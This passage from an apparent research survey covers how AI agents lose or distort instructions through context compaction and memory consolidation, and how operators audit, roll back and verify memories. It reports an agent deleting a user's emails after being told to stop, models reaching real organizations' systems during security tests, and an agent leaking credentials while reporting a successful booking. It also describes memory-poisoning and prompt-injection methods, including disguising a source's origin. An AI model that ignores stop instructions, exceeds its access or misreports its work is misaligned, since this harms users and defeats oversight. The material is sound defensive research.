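The explanation is plausible, but it rests on her account and on screenshots of the chat rather than on the summary itself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and may have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she repeatedly told it to stop.

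When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did, that it had violated the rule, and that it had now written the rule into its MEMORY.md file. That reply is weak evidence of what the model had received during the deletions, because her question repeated the instruction. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the contents of that file survive compaction, so an auditor who copied the store that evening might conclude from the new entry that the agent had ignored a stored instruction. Comparing that copy with an earlier one would show that the rule was added after the deletions.

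*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and the user told it not to act without permission. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletion. Running each of five wordings of that message with 20 random seeds gave 100 sessions.

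In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the 75 that lost it. In the other 47, the agent happened not to delete anything, so a log of its actions would not have shown that the instruction was missing.

The agent still deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. When the user restated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

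### How much compaction loses

Wang and colleagues built a test suite called ConPACT to measure the loss more widely. It concerns *side constraints*, which are instructions about how to do a task that apply for the rest of the session, such as a request to show every draft before sending it. An agent that loses a side constraint still has the goal of the task, so it can go on working normally.

The researchers wrote 15 constraints and inserted each into 50 long contexts from each of three sources: ordinary chats, agents using tools, and long research tasks. A compactor then shortened each context, and a language model judged whether the constraint was still there. Another model had to choose between an action that respected the constraint and one that broke it.

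On average, the compactors kept 17 percent of the constraints. On contexts of 220,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7 and 98 percent, depending on the material. Retention reached about 90 percent on contexts of 10,000 tokens from tool-using agents, and fell as the contexts grew.

Users could improve a constraint's chances of being retained only a little. On the tool-use material, stating that the constraint was important or applied to the whole session raised the best compactor's retention from 24.4 percent to at most 38.3 percent. Repeating the constraint also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

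Inserted sentences are somewhat artificial, so Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, which are requests and bug reports for software projects. No compactor kept more than 28.6 percent of them. Some survived because the agent had restated them while it worked.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest that the damage comes from rewriting the context rather than from shortening it. They point to a study in which replacing old tool output with placeholders let coding agents solve as many tasks as summarizing did, at lower cost. ConPACT complicates this explanation, because a compactor that kept only the last five turns, without rewriting anything, lost almost every constraint in the opening message. Whether the user's own messages survive seems to matter more.

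### Keeping constraints out of the summary

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose storing the constraints separately. A small model reads only the user's messages and copies any constraint it finds into a list, which the harness appends to the summary. The table gives averages across compactors. "Compliant choices" are cases where the model chose the action that respected the constraint.

| Source of the contexts | Constraints in the summary | Constraints in the separate list | Compliant choices with the summary alone | Compliant choices with the list added |
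|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The averages for summaries are below the overall 17 percent, presumably because they cover a different set of compactors, so neither figure should be used as a general rate for compaction. Guessing between the two options would give compliant choices 50 percent of the time, and the summary alone led to hardly more.

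Because a model may choose the compliant option without having seen the constraint, Wang and colleagues also calculate *effective retention*:

$$ER = \frac{\bar c_{\text{comp}} - \bar c_{\text{full}}}{\bar c_{\text{ub}} - \bar c_{\text{full}}}.$$

Here $\bar c_{\text{comp}}$ is the rate of compliant choices after compaction, $\bar c_{\text{full}}$ is the rate with the full history but no constraint, and $\bar c_{\text{ub}}$ is the rate when the constraint follows the summary directly. A score of 0 means the constraint has lost all effect, and 1 means it has lost none. With the separate list, the scores were between 0.957 and 1.005.

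These scores come from constraints that began "For the rest of this session", which are probably easier to detect than a remark in the middle of a real request. The model reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule in a file or a tool result. A system that kept such a list for long would also need to remove constraints the user had withdrawn.

*Governance Decay* (2026) proposes a similar method, Constraint Pinning. The harness reinserts the exact text of the rules after every compaction, and the method adds a check that the new context still entails them. Agents with pinned rules completed 99 percent of permitted actions and wrongly refused 1 percent. When the policy was simply part of the context, they completed 90 percent and wrongly refused 10 percent. When other text claimed to supersede the pinned policies, the violation rate of a simple version of pinning rose from 0 to 17 percent.

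An auditor has to compare every summary with the original transcript. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) observes that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other agents carry each summary forward, so the next compaction works on text that has already lost material. If the first summary dropped a constraint, a diff between the first and second summaries will not show the loss.

If each constraint had its own identifier, ordinary code could do part of that comparison. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, describe how "do not delete outside auth", a limit on which part of a program an agent may touch, could turn into "clean up irrelevant files". They propose a signed record for each rule, with its hash, version, scope and expiry date, which the system checks before any critical action. A missing or altered rule would then be easy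 to detect, but it would still be difficult to decide whether a particular command falls under the rule. Li and colleagues describe their procedure as an illustration rather than a complete checker.

### When consolidation changes who said it

Consolidation can keep a sentence's wording and still change what an agent is allowed to do with it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this *authority collapse*: the memory keeps a claim but loses the information about its source that limited its use. For example, an agent is allowed to update a user's profile if she says that she lives in Seattle, but not if the claim comes from a third party's report and she never confirms it. Both histories can produce the same entry, "The user lives in Seattle."

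Let $p$ be the claim, $H$ the history it came from, and $\ell^\star(p, H)$ the correct authority label. Here $H$ stands for a history, not a hash function. Let $\Pi(\ell)$ be the uses that a label permits and $\hat\Pi(m)$ the uses that the stored memory $m$ implies. A false upgrade occurs when

$$\hat\Pi(m) \nsubseteq \Pi(\ell^\star(p, H)).$$

The memory then implies at least one use that its source does not allow, though the claim may well be true. For example, a calendar can correctly show that Tuesday is free without giving an agent reason to think the user wants a meeting.

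To isolate the effect of the source, Zhan and colleagues wrote pairs of histories with the same claim and the same later task. The user stated the claim in one history, while in the other it came from a tool or the assistant and the user never adopted it. They applied seven kinds of upgrade to each of 50 conversations, which gave 350 pairs. One kind turns an assistant's suggestion into a user's decision, as happened with entry B.

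They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models and found at least one false upgrade in 48 of the 49 combinations. On average, 17.8 percent of the unauthorized claims became memories with too much authority, 8.2 percent entered memory with their limits intact, and 74.0 percent never entered it. About two-thirds of the claims that entered memory therefore gained authority. The only combination with no upgrades discarded all 350 claims.

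Five of the seven sets of instructions came from widely used memory systems (Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta) and were adapted to a common test format. The results show that the problem occurs with more than one prompt and more than one model, but they do not measure how often those products fail.

In a separate test, the researchers supplied the memories directly and observed how the models used them. When the text gave no indication of its source, the models had no way to tell forbidden actions from permitted ones, and took the forbidden action in 50.3 percent of cases and the permitted one in 49.4 percent. Naming the source in the text reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5 percent. Adding a correct authority label as well reduced them to 2.7 percent, while permitted actions rose to 53.9 percent.

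A real system would have to assign the labels itself. In the end-to-end test, a model identified the message behind each memory, and code turned that message's role into a label. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and successful permitted tasks barely changed, from 139 to 140. On the 70 pairs held back for the final test, unauthorized actions fell from 10 to none, though zero in 70 is compatible with a true rate of about 4 percent. Labels also can't restore what consolidation left out, which is one reason fewer than half of the permitted tasks succeeded.

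A text diff can show no changes even when an entry's authority has changed, so an auditor also has to compare each entry's source and label. If the store never held them, the auditor has to go back to the original messages.

### Restoring an earlier state

Once a diff has exposed a bad entry, the operator may want the earlier memory back. ChronoMem adds this function to Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents. At every write, it appends the event to a log, saves a snapshot of the entire memory and moves a pointer called HEAD to the new version. If version $v_j$ includes all events up to number $t_j$, its snapshot is

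$$S(v_j) = \text{snap}(\langle e_1, \dots, e_{t_j} \rangle).$$

The agent reads only the version at HEAD. Saving snapshots takes more storage than saving the changes, but the system can restore a snapshot without replaying the log.

Users seldom know version numbers, so ChronoMem accepts requests in plain language, such as "undo the update about refunds". This is what Su and colleagues call *semantic rollback*. The system keeps a short description of what changed in each version. It searches these descriptions once by matching words and once by comparing embeddings, then combines the two rankings:

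$$RRF(v_j \mid q) = \sum_{m \in \{\text{lex},\, \text{sem}\}} \frac{1}{k_0 + \text{rank}_m(v_j)}.$$

Here $q$ is the request, and $k_0$ is a constant, commonly 60, that keeps a single high rank from dominating the score. With $k_0 = 60$, a version that comes first in both searches scores 2/61. Another model then reorders the best candidates, and the system restores the version ranked first.

ChronoMem often restores the wrong version. On LoCoMo, a collection of very long conversations, its first choice was correct for 20.5 percent of requests, and the right version was among its top five for 38.9 percent. On a second benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, the first-choice figure is 33.4 percent in the results table but 39.4 percent in the text. Because errors are this common, an operator should look at a diff of the proposed version before accepting it.

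Even so, restoring a snapshot worked better than asking a model to ignore what it had learned. Su and colleagues let agents read a whole conversation, requested a rollback and asked about the earlier state. With Llama-3.1-8B on LoCoMo, ChronoMem scored 36.1 percent on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Searching the unrestored memory for relevant passages scored 28.9 percent, and telling the model to act as if the rollback had happened scored 2.3 percent.

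A rollback can also destroy evidence. ChronoMem removes the versions after the one it restores, so an auditor should export them first. After the rollback, ChronoMem tries to update any external search index but does not guarantee that this will succeed, so the index may still contain entries that the memory no longer has.

### Why derived entries survive an undo

Some services let an operator restore a single entry instead of the whole store. Google's Vertex AI, for example, keeps a revision history for each memory. Restoring one entry leaves unrelated entries unchanged, but it also leaves in place entries that the agent derived from its bad version.

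Suppose the shop's agent once merged entry B with notes on complaints and wrote entry D: "Settle small complaints at once with a refund." The operator later deletes entry B. Entry D has its own identifier and contains no reference to the $500 limit or any approval, so it stays in the store, and the agent may keep paying refunds because of it. The system does not update entry D when a source changes, much as a number pasted into a spreadsheet stays the same when someone corrects the original cell.

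To find such entries, an auditor needs the lineage fields that Shah and Kathrotia include in their consolidation records. The auditor lists every entry that used entry B as a source, then every entry that used those, and continues until no new ones appear. Because an entry may have other, sound sources, it is safer to rewrite each one from the sources that remain and compare the result with the old text than to delete the whole list.

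Derived entries can be missed if the lineage has gaps. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that used lineage for a different purpose, restricting access to sensitive data. The system in that study had to record 75 to 90 percent of the lineage to block the leaks the researchers measured.

Even without lineage records, restoring the whole store to a version from before entry B would remove entry D. But it would also remove every sound entry the agent had stored since, such as a corrected staging address. It would leave copies outside the store in place, such as those in the prompt of a running session or in another agent's memory.

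## Checking stored statements against their sources and the environment

A stored statement can have good support and still be false, or be true by luck, so an auditor has to test it twice. The support test compares an entry with the history the agent had when it wrote the entry. The truth test compares the entry with the environment at the moment the agent relies on it. Let $w$ be the time of writing, $H_w$ the messages and tool results up to then, and $W_t$ the state of the environment at a later time $t$. The two tests of an entry $m$ are

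$$H_w \models m \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_t \models m,$$

where $\models$ means that what stands on the left is enough to make $m$ true. The history up to $w$ never changes, so the auditor needs to test support only once, unless someone rewrites the entry. The environment does change, and an entry that was true in March may need another check in July.

| | True when the agent acts | False when the agent acts |
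|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the history** | Entry A, read as the operator's rule: "Production is read-only." | Entry C: the engineer gave db-2 as the staging address, but staging has moved. |
| **Not supported** | The agent guesses the new staging address and happens to be right. | Entry B: the agent proposed a $500 refund limit, and nobody approved it. |

Entry C passes the support test only as a statement about March. The agent treated it as holding until someone said otherwise, but the engineer's message doesn't support that reading, because she said "until the summer migration".

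### How to audit a derivation

Liu and Zhao treat a memory as a conclusion the agent drew from earlier interactions. Their standard, *semantic derivation integrity*, requires the history available when an entry was written to support everything the entry means. Their procedure is called DERIVAUDIT.

1. **Gather the evidence twice.** The first set contains only the passages that the memory writer cited. The second adds up to 12 passages that a keyword search finds elsewhere in the earlier history, with a limit of 16 in total. Neither set includes later interactions, and older memories drawn from the same history don't count as independent evidence.
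2. **Split the entry into obligations.** An obligation is a claim, relation or qualification that has to hold for the whole entry to hold. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, of the job, and that the job caused the move.
3. **Judge each obligation.** Two instances of a language model separately answer whether the obligation is definite enough to judge, whether any of the passages entail it, and whether any entail its opposite. A fixed rule turns the answers into a label: supported, contradicted, insufficient evidence or ambiguous. Another instance settles disagreements without knowing which instance gave which answer.
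4. **Combine the labels.** With $O(m)$ for the obligations of entry $m$, $E$ for the evidence and $\ell$ for the label, the entry passes only if

$$\ell(o, E) = \text{supported} \quad \text{for every } o \in O(m).$$

Entry B contains at least two claims to check: that the limit is $500, and that someone with the authority to approve it did so. The session contains the agent's own proposal of $500 but no approval. An auditor who only searched the session for "refunds" and "$500" would find both and might pass the entry.

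Liu and Zhao record an entry as unresolved when the search reaches its limit without finding enough evidence, because a failed search does not prove that support is missing.

### Missing citations and altered meanings

Liu and Zhao applied the procedure to 400 unedited memories that models had written from two collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5 percent of the LoCoMo memories and 51.0 percent of the HaluMem-Medium memories. In about 60 percent of these cases, the wider history contained the missing support. An auditor who checks only the passages a memory cites would therefore report many sound memories as unsupported.

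Between 17 and 21 percent of all the memories remained unsupported after the wider search. In Liu and Zhao's published examples, most of the words come from the conversation, but the writer has changed how they relate to each other.

| The history | The memory | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sharon hopes to found a sports academy. Her friends are supportive in general. | She is building the academy, and her friends support the effort. | A hope became an activity, and general support became support for one project. |
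| Tim is learning the violin. He has been playing the piano again for four months. | Tim has been learning the violin for four months. | The duration moved to another instrument. |
| Sam is learning to draw. His new phone frustrates him. | Sam is sometimes frustrated with his progress in drawing. | The frustration acquired a different cause. |
| Calvin will continue working with a musician. | Calvin is excited about a new collaboration with the musician. | Something already under way became new. |

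The memory about Tim passed when the models checked it against only its citations, but failed when they checked it against more of the history. A wider search can therefore show that a bad memory is wrong, as well as confirm a good one that would have failed on its citations alone.

Human reviewers agreed with the models' labels on 96.0 percent of a sample, which suggests the labels are reliable. However, the conversations are mostly about people's lives and provide little evidence of how often agents distort permissions or server addresses. Contradicted memories were also rare, so the procedure has been little tested on them.

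### Why scattered evidence misleads a verifier

A harness could run a similar check before saving each entry and reject those that fail. To test this, Liu and Zhao gave three models 391 of the memories, of which 313 had support and 78 did not. The table gives the share of the 78 unsupported memories that each model would have admitted.

| Verifying model | Cited passages only | Wider history | Wider history, with the obligations listed |
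|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

All three models accepted most of the unsupported memories. Showing them more history helped them recognize sound memories with incomplete citations, but Gemma and Llama also accepted unsound ones more often. The improvement for Qwen could be due to chance, since it is based on only 78 cases.

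Liu and Zhao call the underlying difficulty the *distributed-evidence paradox*. Sound memories often combine facts from several conversations, so a verifier that requires all the facts to be in one passage will reject them. But when the facts behind an unsound memory are scattered the same way, each looks plausible, and the verifier tends to miss that nothing connects them. In a controlled test with scattered evidence, Qwen detected only 8.6 percent of the unsound memories when it assessed each one as a whole, and 11.4 percent when it was also given the list of obligations.

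Prompt length does not seem to explain why the unsound memories were accepted. When the researchers replaced the plausible facts with irrelevant text of the same length, acceptance fell from 65–88 percent, depending on the method, to 0–10 percent.

A longer checklist can lead a verifier to reject good entries. When the researchers asked the models to check four extra true statements alongside each sound memory, Gemma's acceptance rate dropped from 93.3 to 2.6 percent and Llama's from 97.4 to 35.5 percent, while Qwen's barely changed.

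Deleting a good entry can be as harmful as keeping a bad one. When a later question depended on a memory, removing that memory raised the failure rate by 93 to 99 percentage points across the three models. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 points on questions the distortion affected. A verifier is therefore more useful to an auditor for choosing which entries a person should read than for deleting entries automatically.

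Checking an entry only when it is first written may not be enough. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated consolidation and looked for changes in whether an event was described as planned, uncertain or complete. With Gemma, the share of memories that had changed in this way rose from 15.8 percent at first writing to 78.1 percent by the fourth round. Other conditions varied between rounds, so consolidation may not account for the whole increase. Still, auditors have good reason to check an entry again after each rewrite.

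### Proposals that become agreements

Errors like entry B, where an agent remembers an unanswered proposal as an agreement, are especially relevant to permissions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 160 scenarios of this kind for *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. In each, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, and the user accepts it, ignores it, accepts it and later revises it, or accepts it only for certain situations. In a control version, the assistant makes no proposal.

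In one scenario, the assistant suggested buying audiobooks narrated by their authors. The user ignored the suggestion and asked when her passport expires. The memory system LangMem still recorded that she "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models in the test later bought one because of this record, without asking her.

Chen and colleagues also replayed the conversations through two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and inspected what each had stored. They ran both agents with two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-Flash.

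| Agent and model | Ignored proposals that stayed in memory | Share of those recorded as confirmed or as user facts | Revisions after which the old value remained | Stored arrangements that kept their limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 65% | 97% | 27% | 73% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 22% | 86% | 47% | 59% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 98% | 0% | 11% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 29% | 100% | 1% | 4% |

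The 86 to 100 percent range in the second column of figures covers both agents and both models, but only proposals that reached memory. As a share of all ignored proposals, false confirmations ranged from about 19 percent for Hermes with DeepSeek to 63 percent for Hermes with Qwen.

Hermes often kept outdated values but preserved most of the limits on an arrangement. OpenJarvis almost never kept outdated values but usually lost the limits. It extracts facts one turn at a time and has no field for acceptance or scope, which may be why a reply such as "only for calls with Leah" disappears. An audit that tested only for outdated values would give OpenJarvis a nearly perfect score.

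The user's response is clearer in these scenarios than in real conversations, where people often carry on with a proposed activity without saying they agree to it. Chen and colleagues examined 395 proposals in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that users explicitly accepted 7.3 percent without limits, ignored 24.3 percent, and went along with 41.3 percent without saying yes. Someone who answers a proposal to book a class with "email me the schedule" probably wants that class, but hasn't asked the assistant to book every future one. An auditor therefore needs to decide in advance what counts as acceptance. Requiring an explicit yes would be reasonable for a standing permission to spend money.

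Chen and colleagues propose a ledger that stores this information separately. For each arrangement, it records who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation supports the entry. A proposal stays "pending" until the user accepts it, and the harness checks the ledger before consequential actions. With LangMem and Qwen, unauthorized actions fell from 44 to 8 percent of the relevant tests. A model writes the ledger, so an auditor still has to compare the entries with the original conversation.

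### How a paraphrase hides an outside source

To check whether a source supports a memory entry, an auditor has to know where the entry came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, recommends that memory systems distinguish raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revised memories. If a system records none of this, an auditor can later examine only the entry's wording.

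A note's wording is a poor guide to its origin because agents rewrite what they read. Suppose the shop's agent reads a forum post claiming that small refunds need no approval, and saves the claim as "Small refunds need no approval." The note is in the agent's usual style, the writer field names the agent, and nothing in the note mentions the forum. When the harness recalls the note weeks later, the model has no reason to treat it differently from something the operator said. This is another way the authority collapse that Zhan and colleagues describe can happen, even if the person who wrote the post meant no harm.

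*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents are prone to this. A model receives instructions, web pages and old memories as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell which statement came from which source. Compaction prompts seldom include an instruction to keep trusted and untrusted material apart, and the harness usually retrieves entries without checking their origin. In tests on the agents OpenClaw and Hermes, about half of the researchers' attacks succeeded.

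Commercial products have had the same weakness. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler discusses MemoryTrap, a method of compromising Claude Code's memory that has since been disclosed and fixed. Attacker-controlled content could reach the agent's persistent memory and other files it trusted, and so influence later sessions. Habler uses the term "trust laundering" for mixing untrusted data with trusted data until the two are hard to separate. He recommends that companies track where memories come from, require authorization for them and give them expiry dates.

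### Signed lineage and origin-bound authority

*MemLineage* (2026) attaches a trust label to each memory entry and protects the label cryptographically, so that tampering is detectable. It also records which earlier entries a new one derives from, including entries that the agent wrote itself. If the justification for a sensitive action derives from untrusted material, the system refuses the action. In tests on three simulated workloads, no attack succeeded, and the protections added less than a millisecond to each memory operation.

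Cryptography can protect a label from later changes, but it can't correct a label that was wrong when it was assigned. The difficult step is working out which sources a paraphrase came from. Louck (2026) points out in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that MemLineage relies on a model for this and treats the entry as trusted if the model finds no link. An attacker can therefore get a text treated as trusted by making its origin hard to recognize.

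Louck calls a defence *malleable* if such a change can raise an entry's authority. Let $D(x)$ be the authority that the defence gives to entry $x$, and let $\tau$ be a transformation available to an attacker, such as having the agent summarize a text. The defence is malleable if, for some $x$ and $\tau$,

$$D(\tau(x)) > D(x).$$

Louck's alternative fixes an entry's authority according to the channel through which its content first arrived:

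- Content from an untrusted outside source cannot authorize any action.
- The agent's own notes can inform an answer but cannot authorize an action.
- Content from the user or a trusted tool can authorize an action.

A note has only as much authority as its least authoritative source, however the agent words it. A trusted tool's output also loses its authority if the tool received untrusted input. To act on an untrusted value, the agent needs either confirmation from two independent trusted sources or a new approval from the user for that exact action. Under these rules, neither the forum note nor entry B could authorize a refund.

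Louck compared this scheme, origin-bound authority, with other defences on eight models. A lineage defence in the style of MemLineage stopped every direct attack but allowed 47 percent of attacks that disguised their origin. In a smaller test with three models, a stricter version that refused unclear cases stopped attacks that used summarization. However, it allowed 74 percent of attacks in which a trusted tool repeated the attacker's text, and it blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. Origin-bound authority stopped all 192 attacks of each type and allowed the same legitimate actions as an agent with no defence.

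The zero is less surprising given that Louck wrote both the rules and most of the attacks. The scheme also blocked all 1,152 attempts in a further test with four attack methods from other researchers, which is more persuasive. Its guarantee depends on correct origin labels, so a compromised tool that the harness still treats as trusted would produce trusted entries. The harness also has to track which sources went into each note, because inherited labels can spread too far, as they can with summaries of mixed content.

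### How far filters at the point of writing hold up

Many defences examine a new entry before the harness saves it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on 1,227 cases of memory poisoning with ten models. Some cases used a single harmful record, some used several records that looked harmless separately and misled the agent only in combination, and some used a record that had no effect until a particular task came up. The table shows how often the agent later behaved as the attacker intended.

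| Defence | Single record | Several records combined | Dormant record | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Model judges each entry before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that filters inherently miss some attacks, because a record can be harmless when the filter sees it and harmful later. The results for the consistency check support this conclusion. The check prevented about nine in ten of the otherwise successful attacks that used a single record, but only 56 percent of those with several records and 64 percent of those with dormant ones. The results for the judging model support it less. That model prevented about three-quarters of the attacks with dormant records, slightly more than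 for single records, so some dormant records evidently look suspicious from the start.

The filters only slightly lowered accuracy on tasks without any poisoning, from 94.4 percent with no defence to between 93.7 and 93.8 percent with the three defences in the table. But even the combined defences let about one attack in nine succeed, so a filtered store still needs an audit.

The benchmark doesn't measure how filters handle honest mistakes. Entry B is a plausible rule for a shop, so a filter that looks for malicious text is unlikely to stop it. A filter that compares new entries with old ones could preserve an error by rejecting the correct staging address because it conflicts with entry C.

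### Asking the environment

An audit that checks whether an entry's sources support it can't find the error in entry C, so someone has to check the database. DERIVAUDIT treats a later change in the world as an update rather than a contradiction, so the entry would pass in July just as it did in March.

A *probe* is a harmless query whose answer would be different if the stored statement were false. Before the shop's agent writes to db-2, the harness could run one in these steps:

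1. Turn the note into a claim about the present: the machine that now answers to the name db-2 is the staging machine.
2. Connect to db-2 and ask the server for its identity.
3. Compare the answer with the operations team's current list of production and staging machines.
4. Send the write over the same connection if the machine is on the staging list, and stop if it is on the production list or on neither.
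5. Log the answer and the time.

The check and the write should use the same connection, because someone could point the name at another machine between the two. The harness should run the probe itself, since a model might skip it or accept an unclear answer.

The reliability of a probe depends on where its answer comes from. Many servers have a setting that names their environment, but a person typed that setting, and it can go out of date just like the agent's note. If the team built the new production machine by copying a staging machine, the setting may still be "staging". Checking the database for customers' orders can lead to the opposite mistake, identifying a staging machine as production, because teams often copy real data into staging for tests. A list that the team maintains separately is better evidence, and agreement between several sources is better still.

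Different entries need different checks, and for some of them the environment has no answer.

| Statement | Possible check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Entry C: db-2 is the staging database | Compare the server's identity with the team's list of machines | Whether the list is up to date |
| Entry A, as a description: production rejects writes | Read the permissions of the agent's account, without attempting a write | Whether other accounts can write |
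| Entry A, as a rule: the agent must not write to production | Ask the operator or read the current policy | Whether the operator has made an exception elsewhere |
| Entry B: someone has approved refunds up to $500 | Look for an approval in the payment system, or ask the user | Whether someone gave approval by another route |

An auditor shouldn't use a probe to decide whether an agent has permission to do something, because an agent may not be allowed to write to production even if its account can.

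Checking every entry before every action would be slow, so it makes sense for a harness to check an entry only when it has passed its expiry date or when the next action would be hard to undo.

### Evaluations that were supposed to be isolated

The people who set up an agent can also be wrong about its environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test of its hacking abilities and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The tests involved third-party evaluation environments. According to Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026), the tests were supposed to run in isolated, fictional environments.

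Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. Fortune (2026) writes that the models broke out of the test environment, while Paganini writes that a misconfigured test gave them access. The difference matters for an audit because the statement that the environment was isolated was true at the start of the run only if a working barrier was in place. If the barrier was missing or open, a probe before the run could have shown that the statement was false. The testers could have had the harness try to contact one of their own outside machines from inside the environment, and cancelled the run if it got through.

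Anthropic found the incidents only after the models had entered the real systems, by reviewing the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment.

Paganini reports that the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real. To judge each model's behaviour, an auditor would need the exact instructions it received and the evidence it encountered. A model whose prompt said that every target was fictional was acting on a false statement in its declared context. A model whose prompt didn't say this may have assumed it because the task looked like an exercise, and correcting the prompt's description of the targets would not address that assumption. Realistic exercises contain details meant to look real, so a model inside one may have trouble telling whether a company's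 name or a working web address is part of the test. The testers can avoid that ambiguity by checking the network from outside the exercise.

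## Finding out whether a memory caused an action

An entry can be in an agent's store, its prompt and even its explanation of what it did without having affected its behaviour. In the online shop, four facts about entry B ("Refunds up to $500 are pre-approved") and the $400 refund need separate evidence.

| Fact about entry B | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The store held it | A copy of the store from the time of the refund | Whether the harness fetched it |
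| The harness retrieved it | The prompt, or hashes of its parts | Whether the model made any use of it |
| The agent cited it | The agent's messages or written reasoning | Whether the agent would have paid anyway |
| It changed the action | Repeated runs of the same event, with and without the entry | Whether it would matter for other requests |

Good logs can establish the first three facts. The last one concerns what would have happened without entry B, which a log of one run can't show.

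### Why the agent's explanation isn't enough

Suppose the agent told the customer, "I have issued your refund under our pre-approved limit." The model generated that sentence from its context, which by then included both entry B and the refund, so it could have written the same thing if the customer's complaint had caused the refund and the limit only supplied a justification. An agent can also act on an entry without mentioning it, or deny remembering something that is in its prompt.

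Asking another model to read the trace is unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites the Who&When benchmark, on which the best model judges identified the step that caused a failure only about 14 percent of the time. One difficulty is that the harmful step often comes after the decision that led to it. In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to pay, calls the refund tool a step later and then writes a polite confirmation. The tool call stands out in the trace, but it only carries out the earlier decision.

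Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They mention a study of 150 traces in which failures to verify work were also frequent in successful runs.

The 14 percent figure comes from a 2025 benchmark, and newer models do better on a related task, though not well enough to rely on. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked three recent models to rank the memories retrieved by an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna by their influence on its behaviour, and checked the rankings against replays. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with worked examples in its prompt, found between 40 and 56 percent of the influential memories, depending on the benchmark, when it was allowed to wrongly flag up to 10 percent of the others.

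In one case, an airline-booking agent retrieved five memories. One looked suspicious by several measures but was harmless. Another looked routine but contained an attacker's payment address. The agent used that address and leaked the user's credentials while reporting a successful booking. Only changing the routine-looking memory prevented the leak.

### Running the event again

In a *counterfactual replay*, the auditor restores the agent and its environment to a point before the decision, changes one memory entry, and lets the same model continue with the same settings and tools. The auditor then compares the result with replays in which the memory is unchanged. The tools have to be copies of the real ones, because a replay connected to the real payment system could issue another refund.

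The result of a test can depend on where the rerun starts. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before the decision fixed and edits only what the model sees when it decides, because full reruns are expensive and can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. This works if the harness first added entry B to the prompt just before the refund. But if the agent had already copied entry B's claim that "the refund is pre-approved" into its plan, deleting the entry later would leave the claim in the plan. The auditor would have to restart from a point before the harness first inserted entry B.

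Deletion is only one way to change an agent's history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of edit, which would answer different questions about the shop.

| Edit | Example | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the text | "The agent proposed a $500 limit. The user has not answered." | Whether an accurate note would have prevented the refund |
| Change the apparent source | The same limit, attributed to the operator | Whether it mattered who seemed to have set it |
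| Substitute neutral text of the same length | A note about packaging | Whether the content mattered or just the length of the prompt |
| Insert text that was absent | Entry A, "Production is read-only", in a prompt that lacked it | Whether the rule would have stopped the write to production |

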